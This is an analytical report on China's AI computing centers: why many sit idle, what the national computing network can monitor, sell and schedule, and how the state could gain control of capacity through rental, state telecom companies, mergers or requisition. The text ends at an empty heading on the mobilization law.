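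Lichuan is a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei. Its center offered a model from the Chinese company iFlytek in 2024 and added all versions of DeepSeek's models in February 2025, for use in tourism, schools, government offices and medicine. CAICT reports that the center's "fill rate" passed 80 percent within three months of going online. CAICT doesn't define the term, which may mean the share of capacity assigned to users rather than how heavily the cards are used, so Lichuan and Ningbo may not be equally busy.

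CAICT chose these centers as good examples, and Lichuan is on its 2025 list of model cases, so they are probably not typical. But they show that a local government can fill a center if it has users and a working service for them. Official incentives explain why so many places build centers, and why they continue after bad news from elsewhere, but not why customers stay away.

### Remote centers can be too slow

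A distant center can be too slow for some uses because every request has to travel there and back. Guo gives a network delay of 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. CAICT's requirement for text chat is about 50 milliseconds, so the network delay alone would make a center in those regions too slow for chat users in Shanghai. Self-driving cars and traffic systems need answers within a few milliseconds, which rules out even a center a few provinces away.

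Distance causes only part of the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a 2,000-kilometer cable adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. If the total delay is 100 milliseconds, most of it must come from indirect routes and crowded equipment, which network companies can improve. CAICT reported in 2025 that delays between the national hubs had fallen to about 20 milliseconds on most routes.

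Many jobs can also tolerate delay. CAICT allows 200 milliseconds for generating images, and a delay of that size makes no practical difference to a fine-tuning job that runs overnight. A remote center with no customers for live services could still have customers for such jobs, so distance can't explain why it has no work at all.

Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-known counterexample. Goldman Sachs counts it among the largest and fastest-growing AI computing clusters in the Asia-Pacific region. Its operating and planned data centers total about 12.5 gigawatts. It had 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025, so the more than tenfold expansion that Huxiu describes includes centers that haven't been built yet. The boom is still real, and Huxiu names DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Apple among the companies that have come to Ulanqab and two other western cities, Qingyang and Zhongwei.

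Huxiu credits Ulanqab's growth to cheap electricity, strong government support and its closeness to Beijing. Ulanqab is far from Shanghai and Guangzhou but only a few hundred kilometers from Beijing, which has one of China's largest concentrations of AI companies. Its growth therefore shows only that a western location is no obstacle when the connection is short and large customers commit. A county center in Gansu or Xinjiang may have equally cheap power but lack both advantages.

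### Pretraining customers disappeared

Many of the centers planned in 2023 and 2024 were meant to rent whole clusters to companies training their own large models. In 2024, 144 companies registered with the internet regulator to develop such models. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports, citing the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, that only about a tenth of them were still investing in large-scale training in 2025.

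DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, made the change much faster. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a far lower cost, and anyone could download it. A bank or hospital group that had considered training a model from scratch could now adapt a finished one. CAICT says fine-tuning smaller models for particular industries makes up 90 percent of training use cases.

Construction takes too long for a center to follow such a change. Guo says it usually takes two to three years, and even the fastest project on record, a prefabricated center in Wuhu, took nine months. A center approved for training in 2023 could easily have opened in 2025, when demand had shifted to inference.

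The training cards are still useful, and CAICT recommends those with large memory for running big models. But the rest of the business has to change. A pretraining customer rents whole servers by the month and brings its own engineers, while an inference customer wants part of a card at certain hours, with a model already installed and a quick response. To serve inference customers, the center needs software that divides cards among many users and moves work between cards.

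It is uncertain how far demand has shifted from training to inference. CAICT's 2026 study puts training at more than 70 percent of current demand, but it also cites a forecast from the market research firm IDC that inference would take 72.6 percent of China's AI computing in 2025. Guo puts training's share at 25 percent. The lower figure for training fits the growth in token use better.

DeepSeek's R1 can't have started the problem, because Light Reading and the South China Morning Post had already reported idle centers in autumn 2024. Some centers even benefited from R1. Lichuan attracted users with DeepSeek's models while centers that had counted on pretraining customers were losing them.

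### Rents fell below running costs

At the peak of the boom, a server with eight Nvidia H100s rented for about 180,000 yuan a month. By March 2025 the price was about 75,000, MIT Technology Review reported. Per card-hour, the price fell from about 31 yuan to about 13.

MIT Technology Review also found that an owner can lose less by leaving a center switched off, because the income from a few rented servers doesn't cover the electricity and maintenance. The western center with places for about 1,000 cards, for example, costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. If it has 500 cards and rents them out 30 percent of the time, it sells about 1.3 million card-hours a year and needs almost 23 yuan for each to cover its costs. Even if all its cards were H100s, renting them at the 2025 price would bring in only about 17 million yuan.

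Whether the center should close depends on which costs would stop. Closing would eliminate most of the spending on power and repairs, but the loan payments would continue and the cards would still lose value. Suppose 20 million of the 30 million yuan would stop. The center would then lose 13 million yuan a year if it stayed open and 10 million if it closed. A little more business would make reopening worthwhile, so the owner of a closed center may readily accept a government offer that pays for power and staff.

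Sometimes even free computing does not attract enough customers. A new center in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, gave computing vouchers to local technology companies and still had trouble finding clients, according to MIT Technology Review. Sixth Tone describes the vouchers more hopefully, as an early sign that cheap computing could support new companies in poorer regions. But vouchers can only help companies that have something to run and people who can run it.

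Other local governments pay part of users' computing bills. Hubei budgeted 50 million yuan in 2025 for vouchers that covered 10 percent of what users actually spent, and Wuhu sets aside 100 million yuan a year, according to Huxiu. A voucher that covers only 10 percent mostly helps customers who would have bought computing anyway.

Prices have since recovered for the best cards. Guo reports five-year-old cards priced at 70 percent of their original price, which would make no sense if the market were still collapsing. A Tencent executive quoted by Yicai Global said computing rental grew 62 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In November the market data company SMM began publishing an index of rental prices by GPU model, which should make it easier to check whether weaker cards have recovered too.

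### The chips lack good software

Programmers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. CUDA includes libraries of ready-made code, tested over many years, for the calculations that models need. When a company moves a model to another brand of chip, some of this code may be missing or slow. The company's engineers have to rewrite code, check that the results are still correct and find the cause when a job stops after three days. Guancha writes that most Chinese chips can run the models, but that engineers have trouble making them run as efficiently as with CUDA.

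A small customer won't spend months on this to save on rent. With few customers, the chip maker has less reason to improve the software, and the next customer finds the same faults. Huawei has enough users to support a fairly complete set of tools, but many smaller brands do not.

A center with untuned software can seem to have much weaker chips than it really has. When China Telecom engineers in Guangdong tuned a large DeepSeek model for a system of Ascend cards, each card produced 2.5 to 4.3 times as much output as before, according to CAICT. A poor network can also reduce output, and Guancha estimates that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 cards may do less work than a well-tuned one of 200.

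Alibaba provides the clearest evidence that cards from a brand other than Nvidia or Huawei can be kept busy. It has installed more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu cards in its public cloud, where almost no card is idle. Alibaba can write the software, supply much of the work and fix faults itself, none of which a city that bought 1,000 cards from a small maker can do.

A statement from Moore Threads, one of the smaller chip makers, is less convincing. Its senior vice president, Dong Longfei, told 杨 (*WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, 2026) that computing is in short supply and compared the present to an age of railway building, when cement is always scarce. Dong sells chips and was speaking of the whole industry, so the remark doesn't show that the company's cards in local centers are busy.

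Software explains idle centers better than the age of their chips does, because an old card with good software is easier to rent out than a new one that customers can't use. Huxiu notes that Nvidia now releases a new generation about every 12 months, down from 18 to 24, and warns that some centers are out of date when they open. But some five-year-old cards are still worth most of their purchase price.

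### Operators lack the skills

Guo writes that many local governments still treat computing centers like property developments, completing the building and then waiting for tenants. But a cluster also needs staff to install models, divide work among cards, find faulty connections and help customers whose jobs fail.

The Economic Daily describes a center whose team did not know the chips' basic software libraries. Use stayed low for a long time, then rose above 80 percent after the manufacturer's engineers moved in to tune the system. The newspaper doesn't name the center or say what the figure measures, and the engineers may have brought customers with them. But the owner, site and chips apparently stayed the same, so this is the closest thing to an experiment on the causes of idleness.

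Skill also helps explain why Paratera was almost fully booked in 2025 while many small centers, according to Huxiu, run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Paratera may also have better cards and locations, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Zheng proposes that an outsider test a center by asking how many days pass between a customer signing a contract and that customer's first production job running steadily. A skilled operator should be able to give a number and name customers who can confirm it. If nobody at the center has measured this, the center may have had very few customers or no staff who knew how to serve them.

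### The project was built for something else

A computing center can succeed for its developer even if nobody uses its cards, because the project can bring land, cheap loans, tax relief and low-priced electricity. MIT Technology Review reported that some investors wanted these benefits more than they wanted AI customers, and that some sold the subsidized power back to the grid.

Construction subsidies add to the temptation to build. Hunan pays 10 percent of the cost of equipment and software for AI projects above 50 PFLOPS, up to 20 million yuan, according to Huxiu. The developer gets this money for buying equipment, even if it sits idle. Hu Rong, who chairs a state-owned data company in Wuhu, has warned against speculating in GPUs as if they were houses, because chips lose value with age.

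Weak finances can stop a project before it has any computing capacity. Nongshang Environment halted all work at a computing center in Guangzhou in early 2026 because its money had run out and shareholders had not paid in their capital. Another listed company, Pingzhi Information, announced that it had won nine bids for computing projects, but only three led to formal contracts.

Ulanqab also has cheap power and official backing, but large companies came to use its computing, so government support doesn't always produce empty buildings. Payments tied to actual use are safer, and the Economic Daily recommends that local governments subsidize customers rather than builders. Zhengzhou's experience suggests that this works only where suitable customers exist.

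### Some halls have no chips

The hall for 100,000 cards in Huxiu's western park may be empty simply because there aren't enough AI chips to fill it. Huxiu says local governments have built many centers without enough chips to put in them. Chinese factories meet only about 60 percent of demand and the largest companies buy first, so a small city may wait a long time for the cards it wants.

Such a hall could help a national run only as a place to install new cards, if its power supply, cooling and network were good enough. A buyer with enough influence to obtain 100,000 scarce cards would have many other buildings to choose from.

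### What has improved since 2025

Demand for inference has grown the most. Token use rose by at least 40 percent between the end of 2025 and March 2026, and a center that can run popular models well now has a much larger market than when R1 appeared. The state telecom companies have benefited. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130 percent in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's comparable business grew 95 percent. Rents for the best cards have also recovered.

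Distance is becoming less of a problem as high-speed lines get cheaper. A line that might have cost more than 1 million yuan a year now costs 200,000 to 300,000, according to the China Securities Journal. This makes it practical to send large files and flexible jobs to western centers. Lower prices don't reduce the delay caused by distance, however, so services that need answers within a few milliseconds will stay close to their users.

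Software for domestic chips has improved unevenly. Huawei's cards are in demand, and large companies have shown that they can make other domestic cards work. But the Economic Daily still listed weak software as a long-term problem in November 2026, and Guo reports that most centers with cards from minor brands are idle. Skilled operators are also still scarce. A center with good cards could solve this fairly quickly by hiring an outside operator, but an operator has little reason to take over a center with bad cards.

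The incentives to build centers have changed less than the official warnings suggest. For the newest projects, officials ask for customer orders before approval and bring in professional operators, according to the Securities Times's *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (2026). But the Bank of China has promised at least 300 billion yuan in financing for 100 major centers, and the NDRC cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Requiring orders could prevent new empty centers, but it doesn't help those that have already opened without orders.

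A center can have several of these problems at once, so the order of fixes matters. It needs accelerator cards before better software can help, and working software before vouchers are useful.

| Cause | Visible signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Officials get credit for building | Announcements give investment, racks and PFLOPS but no customers or card-hours | Require orders before approval; judge officials on paid and productive use |
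| The site is too slow for live services | Measured delay to users is above 50 ms; training and overnight jobs still run well | Improve the route; sell fine-tuning, image generation and other work that can wait |
| Pretraining customers disappeared | The plan dates from 2023 or 2024; the center rents only whole servers by the month | Install popular models, divide the cards and sell small amounts |
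| Rents are below running costs | Working cards are switched off; the center reopens when prices rise | Share the site's costs among more customers, merge with a larger operator or close |
| The chips have weak software | Cards of a minor brand; customers leave after trials; the same model runs far better on other cards | Have the chip maker adapt common models; replace cards that nobody will support |
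| The operator lacks skills | Long waits before a first job runs; frequent failures; similar centers nearby are busy | Bring in the manufacturer's engineers or a professional operator |
| The developer wanted land, credit or power | No customers named in the plan; the owner has no computing business; power use doesn't match the work | Pay subsidies only for verified use; recover land or aid if the center stays empty |
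| The hall has no chips | Low rack occupancy; no delivery records for cards | Stop counting it as computing capacity; use the building for other equipment |

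## What the state can already see, sell and schedule

Beijing is building a national computing network partly to help centers with working cards but too few local customers find customers elsewhere. Reports say that the network "pools", "connects" or "dispatches" computing power, as if officials could already direct most of the country's cards. These words cover four different powers. Seeing means knowing which cards exist and how busy they are. Selling means offering spare capacity from many owners in one marketplace. Scheduling means sending each job to a single center that has room for it. Ordering means making many centers work on one task, whether or not their owners want to.

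For a national training run, the state would need either the authority to order owners to take part or the consent of every owner. An official may know that 500 cards in Gansu are idle but have no right to use them.

| Program | Who runs it | Power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Register of centers with more than 100 racks | MIIT | Seeing, from the owners' own entries |
| Monitoring platform at Pengcheng Laboratory | The laboratory, which supplies the National Data Administration | Live seeing of most AI capacity; scheduling as a test |
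| National interconnection platform and regional nodes | MIIT, CAICT and local companies | Seeing and selling; scheduling for owners who have joined |
| City platforms, as in Shanghai and Wuxi | Varies by city | Selling, and scheduling of separate jobs |
| Telecom companies' own platforms, as in Hubei | State telecom companies | Scheduling within their own centers and those of partners |
| Curbs on construction | NDRC | None of the four; they affect what gets built |

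### Seeing: how much capacity officials can monitor

MIIT keeps a register of computing centers. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) gave operators one week to enter or update every center with more than 100 standard racks. A hundred standard racks have 250 kilowatts of power, enough for roughly 300 A100s and their servers, so the register should include most centers of 100 PFLOPS or more if owners fill in the form correctly.

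Live monitoring is newer. Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, runs what Hunan Provincial Government's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026) calls a "monitoring and scheduling test platform". It covers the ten main clusters in the eight hub regions and some centers elsewhere. Deng Qing, who works on the network at the laboratory, says nobody can schedule capacity efficiently without data on its location, workload and use. According to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), the laboratory supplies its database to the National Data Administration, which can look up the operating status of each center in it.

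CGTN (2026) reported that the platform had "connected" 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72 percent of China's AI computing, by the end of March 2026. "Connected" means that the platform receives data about the cards, not that the laboratory can run programs on them.

A later figure gives a lower share. On August 29, a National Data Administration official said the platform covered 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million PFLOPS at the end of July, according to DoNews' *我国智算总规模达245万PFLOPS，超八成集中于国家枢纽* (2026). DoNews labels the article as machine-written, so the 1.45 million figure needs confirmation, but the 2.45 million total matches Xinhua's report.

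| EFLOPS | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI computing | 1,882 | 2,450 |
| Monitored | 1,370 | 1,450 |
| Not monitored | 512 | 1,000 |
| Monitored share | 73% | 59% |

If both sets of figures are right, the platform added 80 EFLOPS in four months while the country added 568. The platform's share would then have fallen because new centers opened faster than the laboratory could connect them, and the capacity outside the platform would have almost doubled.

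In September, MIIT announced that China had achieved integrated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If "nationwide" means every card, the claim seems inconsistent with a share of 59 percent. The word may mean only that all regions now send some data, or MIIT may be describing its own separate system.

The monitoring's usefulness depends on what centers have to report. The city of Xiamen has published the technical rules for its own platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025). Every day a center sends the brand, model and peak speed of each card, the server that holds it, the names of customers, and how much capacity is sold and unsold. It also sends the hourly load on each customer's cards, and files its contracts separately.

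Xiamen defines a center's "usage rate" as the share of its capacity assigned to customers, whether or not they are using it. The city also collects hourly load data, so it can distinguish unrented cards from rented cards that are idle, which is impossible from the published national averages. With both kinds of data, a city could answer most of the questions that reports of idle centers leave open.

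The daily data would still not be enough to plan a large training run. They include how much of the network's bandwidth customers use, but not how fast the links between servers are or how often cards fail. If a card's peak speed is a range, the center reports the highest value. An organizer would have to ask each center for the missing information or run tests to get it.

### Selling: what the platforms offer and what customers buy

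In July 2025 Reuters reported that MIIT was working with China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom on a platform to sell surplus computing power. The official basis is MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for interconnection that the ministry issued that May. Under the plan, the country should have common standards, identifiers and platforms by 2026, and the leading computing companies should have connected their public capacity. By 2028 standardized interconnection should basically cover public capacity throughout China.

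"Public" here seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, as in "public cloud", since the plan applies the word to companies as well as state facilities. Clusters that Alibaba or ByteDance keep for their own models would then not count as public.

MIIT's official explanation of the plan describes "interconnection" as capacity that users can query, communicate with and call on. To join, a center needs a standard identifier and a standard software interface, but not a cable fast enough to let its cards train a model together with cards in another city. The plan does include clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 cards that mix different chips in one training job, but as a research goal.

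CAICT had already launched a national platform in July 2024. Users could search it for available cards and servers, compare providers and buy what they needed, according to a 2024 brief on the financial news site cnfin.com. Several counts describe what has happened since:

- Ten provincial-level regions had linked their platforms to the national one by August 2025, according to Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*.
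- The government had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, China Daily reported. Approval doesn't show how many of them are working.
- The national platform listed more than 2,000 computing products and over 300 large models in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

The reported count of 578 connected "resource pools" is hard to interpret because a pool can be any size and Xiamen's rules let one center report several. CAICT's figure of 100 EFLOPS for the national platform is still the most informative. It is only about 5 percent of the AI capacity China had in March 2026, so officials can offer far less for sale than the 72 percent that Pengcheng Laboratory monitored.

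Listed capacity is much larger than sales. Shanghai's platform listed over 18,000 PFLOPS in July 2025, according to CAICT, which gives no sales figure for Shanghai. The capacity came from the three telecom companies, Alibaba, Baidu and others, and some of the cards were in Karamay, in Xinjiang, and Changsha, in Hunan. Shanghai had about 100,000 PFLOPS at the time, so the platform would have listed less than a fifth of the city's capacity even if every card had been local.

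For Wuxi, an industrial city west of Shanghai, it gives both sides. The platform had gathered 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers, 524 of them from outside the city. It had served 17 companies and made sales of 23.99 million yuan, or about 1.4 million per customer. The value of the listed capacity puts these sales in proportion:

3,555 PFLOPS ÷ 0.312 ≈ 11,400 A100s

11,400 × 8,760 hours ≈ 100 million card-hours a year

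At March 2025 H100 rents, or about 4.3 yuan an hour for each A100's worth of peak speed, Wuxi's listed capacity would have brought in about 430 million yuan in a year. The platform's sales of 24 million yuan are less than 6 percent of that. CAICT doesn't say what period the sales cover, so the true share would be higher if they took a few months and lower if they took more than a year.

This figure measures how much business the platform brought the 20 centers, which was little. It doesn't measure their utilization, because they also have customers of their own. A marketplace can help buyers find a suitable center they didn't know about, but it can't make them want a card with poor software. Owners of full centers also have little reason to list their capacity, so a platform may well end up with a large share of the cards that customers avoid.

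### One job from request to bill

*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official plan for building the regional and industry nodes, describes how a platform should handle a job. Before serving customers, a center registers with the node's service center and receives a unique identifier. The node files the identifier with the national node and links its software to the center's to track what the center has available. Companies that want to resell the center's capacity or schedule jobs on it must also register.

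Suppose a software company in Shanghai wants to fine-tune a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of hospital text, and needs the result by morning. It asks the service center for 64 cards about as fast as an A100. The service center then searches two systems, one with data on available computing and the other with data on network routes and their speeds. It might match the company with a center in Gansu that has eight free servers.

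Next the company has to move its data. The text is about 20 gigabytes, which takes less than three minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. If the company had 10 terabytes of medical scans instead, sending them over the same line would take about 22 hours, and a closer center might be better. The node's software can also arrange a dedicated line from a telecom company.

A scheduling company sends the job to the center and is responsible for seeing that it runs. At six operations per parameter and token, the job needs 3 × 10^20 operations. If the cards achieve 45 percent of their peak speed, the calculation is:

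3 × 10^20 ÷ (0.45 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 594 card-hours

On 64 cards this takes a little over nine hours. While the job runs, the node collects data about the center, the line and the application, and sends it to the national node.

The price depends on what the seller counts. MIIT's action plan encourages sales by the card-hour, and at 4.3 yuan per card-hour the company would pay about 2,600 yuan. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan per unit, which is the work an A100 does in an hour at peak speed, its chairman told the China Securities Journal. If its meter counts only useful arithmetic, the job uses 267 units and costs about 4,800 yuan. Paying by the unit costs more for this efficient job, but it would cost less for a customer whose cards average less than about a quarter of their peak speed.

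The job stays in one center throughout, and the plan for the nodes has no step for splitting a job among several. If the company had asked for 20,000 cards, the platform could have searched for a cluster of that size, but it couldn't have combined 40 centers with 500 cards each to create one.

### Scheduling: what works now and what is years away

Scheduling is easiest where one company owns most of the centers. China Mobile's branch in Hubei has 27 city-level data centers and 42 computing nodes that are working or under construction, and it also draws on idle capacity from other owners, according to the Hunan Provincial Government. Its network delay is 1 millisecond within a city, 5 across the province and 10 between Wuhan and the national hubs. Zhang Huawei, who manages the company's scheduling software, says urgency, budget and the type of chip should determine where each job runs.

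In the same article, Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane, while training a large model can wait in line and run where delays are longer. This is true of the delay between the customer and the center, but it does not mean that the cards in a training job can tolerate slow links to each other.

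Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, outlined the network's future at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) quotes his three stages:

| Stage | What it involves | Gao's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | A single database of computing resources, updated in real time | About 70% complete |
| Coordinating jobs | Scheduling among selected participants, at first inside companies or between partners, and not for the public | The next five years |
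| Seamless service | Jobs move among many providers, and users don't know where they run | One or two decades |

In China Daily, Gao describes the first stage as "pooling computing resources nationwide", and he explains in the next sentence that he means entering them in a database. The 70 percent is therefore the share of China's cards listed in the database, not the share that already work together. If the National Data Administration's July figure is right, the listed share had fallen to about 59 percent by the end of that month.

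By Gao's account, China has made most of its progress in seeing its computing resources and is only starting to schedule them. Shanghai's platform already schedules jobs across cities and owners, which seems to put it ahead of his timetable. The difference is probably that a customer in Shanghai chooses from a list of offers, while Gao describes a network that automatically assigns jobs to different companies' centers. Neither automatic assignment nor the seamless service of his last stage requires centers to combine their cards for one task.

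### Can the network fill the idle centers?

Chen Yili, the CAICT engineer who gave the figure of 7,000 licensed centers, gave the most confident account. According to Reuters, he told the same conference in June 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", which would organize and schedule the work. Users would state how much computing and network capacity they needed, without having to consider which chips they were using.

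Chen Yili's description is realistic for many customers. A company that sends questions to a finished model gets text back and has no reason to care whether an Nvidia or a Huawei card produced it. The center's staff must adapt the model to the chip, but only once for all users. The description therefore fits the platform's 300 models better than its lists of cards.

It is much less realistic for customers who bring their own training code, most of it written for CUDA. In 2025 Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* called it impossible to combine Nvidia and Huawei hardware in a single, seamless cloud. The article suggested that MIIT might have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help centers with Nvidia cards but perhaps not those with Huawei's.

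Part of that forecast was wrong, since centers with Ascend cards have filled up. But its underlying point holds for the smaller brands, because a platform that lets users choose their hardware exposes those brands to the same preferences that left their chips idle.

Other doubts concern distance. Industry sources and government advisers told Reuters that the technology for delivering computing power to users in real time was still underdeveloped. "Eastern Data, Western Computing" aimed for a delay of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager said that many western centers missed this target. That is consistent with CAICT's finding that most routes between the hubs had reached about 20 milliseconds, because a center may have a poor connection to its own hub. The government has since supported more than 70 high-capacity links between hubs and major regions, and network performance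 between the hubs concerned has improved by 10 percent, according to IT之家.

Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that the savings from running a center in the west had to be weighed against worse performance and access. That objection is weak for overnight jobs such as the hospital company's, where a national marketplace could help remote centers most. Wuxi's sales suggest that a marketplace alone will not be enough. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said in September 2026 that policy attention had moved from building centers to whether companies can find, schedule and use the computing, according to China Daily.

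### Curbs on new centers

Beijing has more direct influence over centers that haven't been built yet. The clearest of the curbs that came with the NDRC's 2025 assessment is the ban on local governments joining small projects. New centers also need a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use, but Reuters's source gave no numbers for either, so an outsider can't check whether a center meets them.

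Some accounts mention a target of 60 percent. How strict that is depends on what it measures. If it refers to rack occupancy, the national average of 71.4 percent in June 2026 was already above it. If it refers to the use of installed cards, it would rule out most of the state-owned and western centers for which Guo gives 25 to 45 percent.

It is also unclear how much the curbs have achieved. The cancellations Reuters counted began in early 2024, a year before the assessment, so local governments may have dropped many of the projects for lack of money or customers.

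Beijing may have tightened its rules on data centers further in 2026. On July 8, Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, reported a rumor that the NDRC and MIIT had circulated guidance on which data centers local governments may build (*MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds*, 2026). Local governments were still keen to build later that month, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post (*Backlash vs boom*, 2026). Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, was to get a 100 billion yuan computing park by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan center with 15,000 PFLOPS, equal to about 48,000 A100s, and planned to double it.

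Both projects may have approval, so neither proves that local officials are defying Beijing. They do show that a ban on small projects still allows very large ones. A shift from small centers to large clusters could help a national run. But if the NDRC insists on customers in advance, new centers will open with less spare capacity, so effective curbs would shrink the idle reserve.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

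In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. According to unnamed sources, state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centers and connect them by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The total would exclude spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

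No official document for such a plan has surfaced, but an official had already cited a similar figure. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or roughly 2 trillion over five years. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) argues that Bloomberg's number is this same 2 trillion yuan.

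Trivium may be right about the number, but the two reports describe different things. Shen was forecasting investment from all sources in data infrastructure, which includes more than AI data centers. Bloomberg described mostly public money and named the companies that would run the centers. The matching totals could be a coincidence, or officials could have built a new program around an old figure. The 2 trillion figure is best treated as provisional until Beijing publishes it.

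Two larger totals have been published. The NDRC's is 4 trillion yuan for computing networks, which its spokesperson Jiang Yi said would come mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). MIIT's is 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). The three totals overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money more than once.

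### Ordering: why none of the programs provides it

In June 2026 the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network, while the government coordinated and gave guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). MIIT's interconnection plan also puts the market in the lead. An owner who joins the network agrees to list capacity and accept jobs on certain terms, and can presumably refuse to give up every card for three months. Any legal power the state may have to override that refusal is separate from what the network's software can do.

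A company that owns its centers doesn't need such powers. China Mobile can stop taking customers at its Harbin cluster and use it to train one model, and the state, which owns China Mobile, can press it to do so. If Bloomberg's account is right and state telecom companies operate most of the new centers, Beijing would gain this kind of control over them without taking anything from a city or county. That could cover a lot of capacity. MIIT's plan calls for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, nearly four times the total of September 2026. Even if every card now in China still worked then, about three-quarters of the country's capacity would be in equipment not yet installed.

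## Whether the state could take over the centers

Beijing could get control of more computing capacity in four main ways. It could pay for it, instruct the state telecom companies, merge local centers into a central operator, or requisition equipment in an emergency. The times in the table are rough estimates for getting control of the cards, and making the cards work together would take longer.

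| Route | Who decides | Legal basis | Who gets paid | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying capacity | The buyer and each owner | Contract | The owner, at market price | Weeks |
| Instructing telecom companies | The central government, as controlling owner | Shareholder rights | The telecom company, and perhaps the customers it drops | One to three months |
| Merging local centers | Local governments, under pressure from Beijing | State-asset and company law | Lenders and private shareholders; state owners may get nothing | One to two years |
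| Requisition | The national legislature's standing committee, then governments at county level or above | National Defense Mobilization Law | The owner, for direct losses | Days or weeks after mobilization begins |

### Paying for capacity, or telling state companies to provide it

A ministry or state laboratory can rent cards like any other customer, though public bodies normally have to invite competing bids. At the March 2025 price of about 13 yuan per card-hour, 10,000 H100s for 100 days would cost 312 million yuan, little more than 1 percent of the state investment Reuters found for 2024. The best cards have become more expensive since then, and such a large order would push the price up further, but Beijing could still afford it. Finding the cards would be harder because the owners of good clusters already have customers, though owners of empty centers would probably sign at once.

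The state telecom companies are the next easiest source. The central government controls their parent groups and the Communist Party picks their top managers, so they would find it hard to refuse an instruction to clear a cluster. But the groups run their main businesses through listed companies, whose outside shareholders would lose money if the state paid less than the market price. Customers with contracts could claim compensation. The companies would also give up revenue from AI computing, which was growing fast in early 2026.

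These companies also hold a slightly larger share of the market than all the local state platforms combined, so Beijing would have reason to turn to them before trying to take anything from a city.

### Merging the local centers

State ownership of a city-owned center doesn't by itself give the central government the right to use it. Under China's 2008 law on state-owned enterprise assets, the State Council (the central government's cabinet) acts as owner of some state-owned companies, and local governments act as owners of the rest. In the case of a city-owned center, the city holds shares in the company that owns the cards.

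A clause in the draft of a new state assets law would help Beijing justify transferring the centers, but it is not a new power to seize local companies. Xinhua reported on November 2, 2026, that the draft had reached its second reading. Under the clause, the State Council would act as owner of large companies vital to the economy and national security, and of state-invested companies in fields such as important infrastructure, which could plausibly include computing centers. The 2008 law already contains nearly the same clause, and cities have kept their centers under it.

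In practice Beijing would have to persuade or pressure the city into agreeing. State bodies can transfer shares in wholly state-owned companies to each other without payment, so a merger need not cost the central operator anything up front. The closest precedent is China Tower, which the three telecom companies founded in July 2014 to run their mobile phone masts. It took over their existing masts 15 months later, in October 2015. Those three owners all answered to the central government, and the computing centers have far more owners.

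Private partners make a takeover slower, because a city can't give away shares that belong to a server maker or a private fund. Under China's Company Law, a merger needs at least two-thirds of the votes, so a partner with more than a third can block it. Creditors can also demand repayment or new security for their loans within 30 days of receiving notice of a merger.

Debt is probably the largest obstacle. Many of the city companies that own centers were already heavily in debt, and Huxiu warns that further losses would add to local debt. If a bank holds the servers as collateral, its claim normally survives a change of owner, so a central operator that took over a center without dealing with the loan could lose the servers to the bank.

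Local officials may also resist because handing over a center gives someone else the credit for any later success. The transfer also requires a valuation, which could force them to record a loss on a prestigious project. But a city that can't pay its loans may be glad to give up its center if the debt goes with it, so the worst centers might be the easiest for Beijing to get.

A new owner brings skilled staff only if it already employs them. A management contract may fix a staff shortage faster than a merger, because an experienced company runs the cluster while the city keeps its shares and its debt. The center described in the Economic Daily, which became busy once the manufacturer's engineers arrived, apparently kept its owner.

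### What the mobilization law allows

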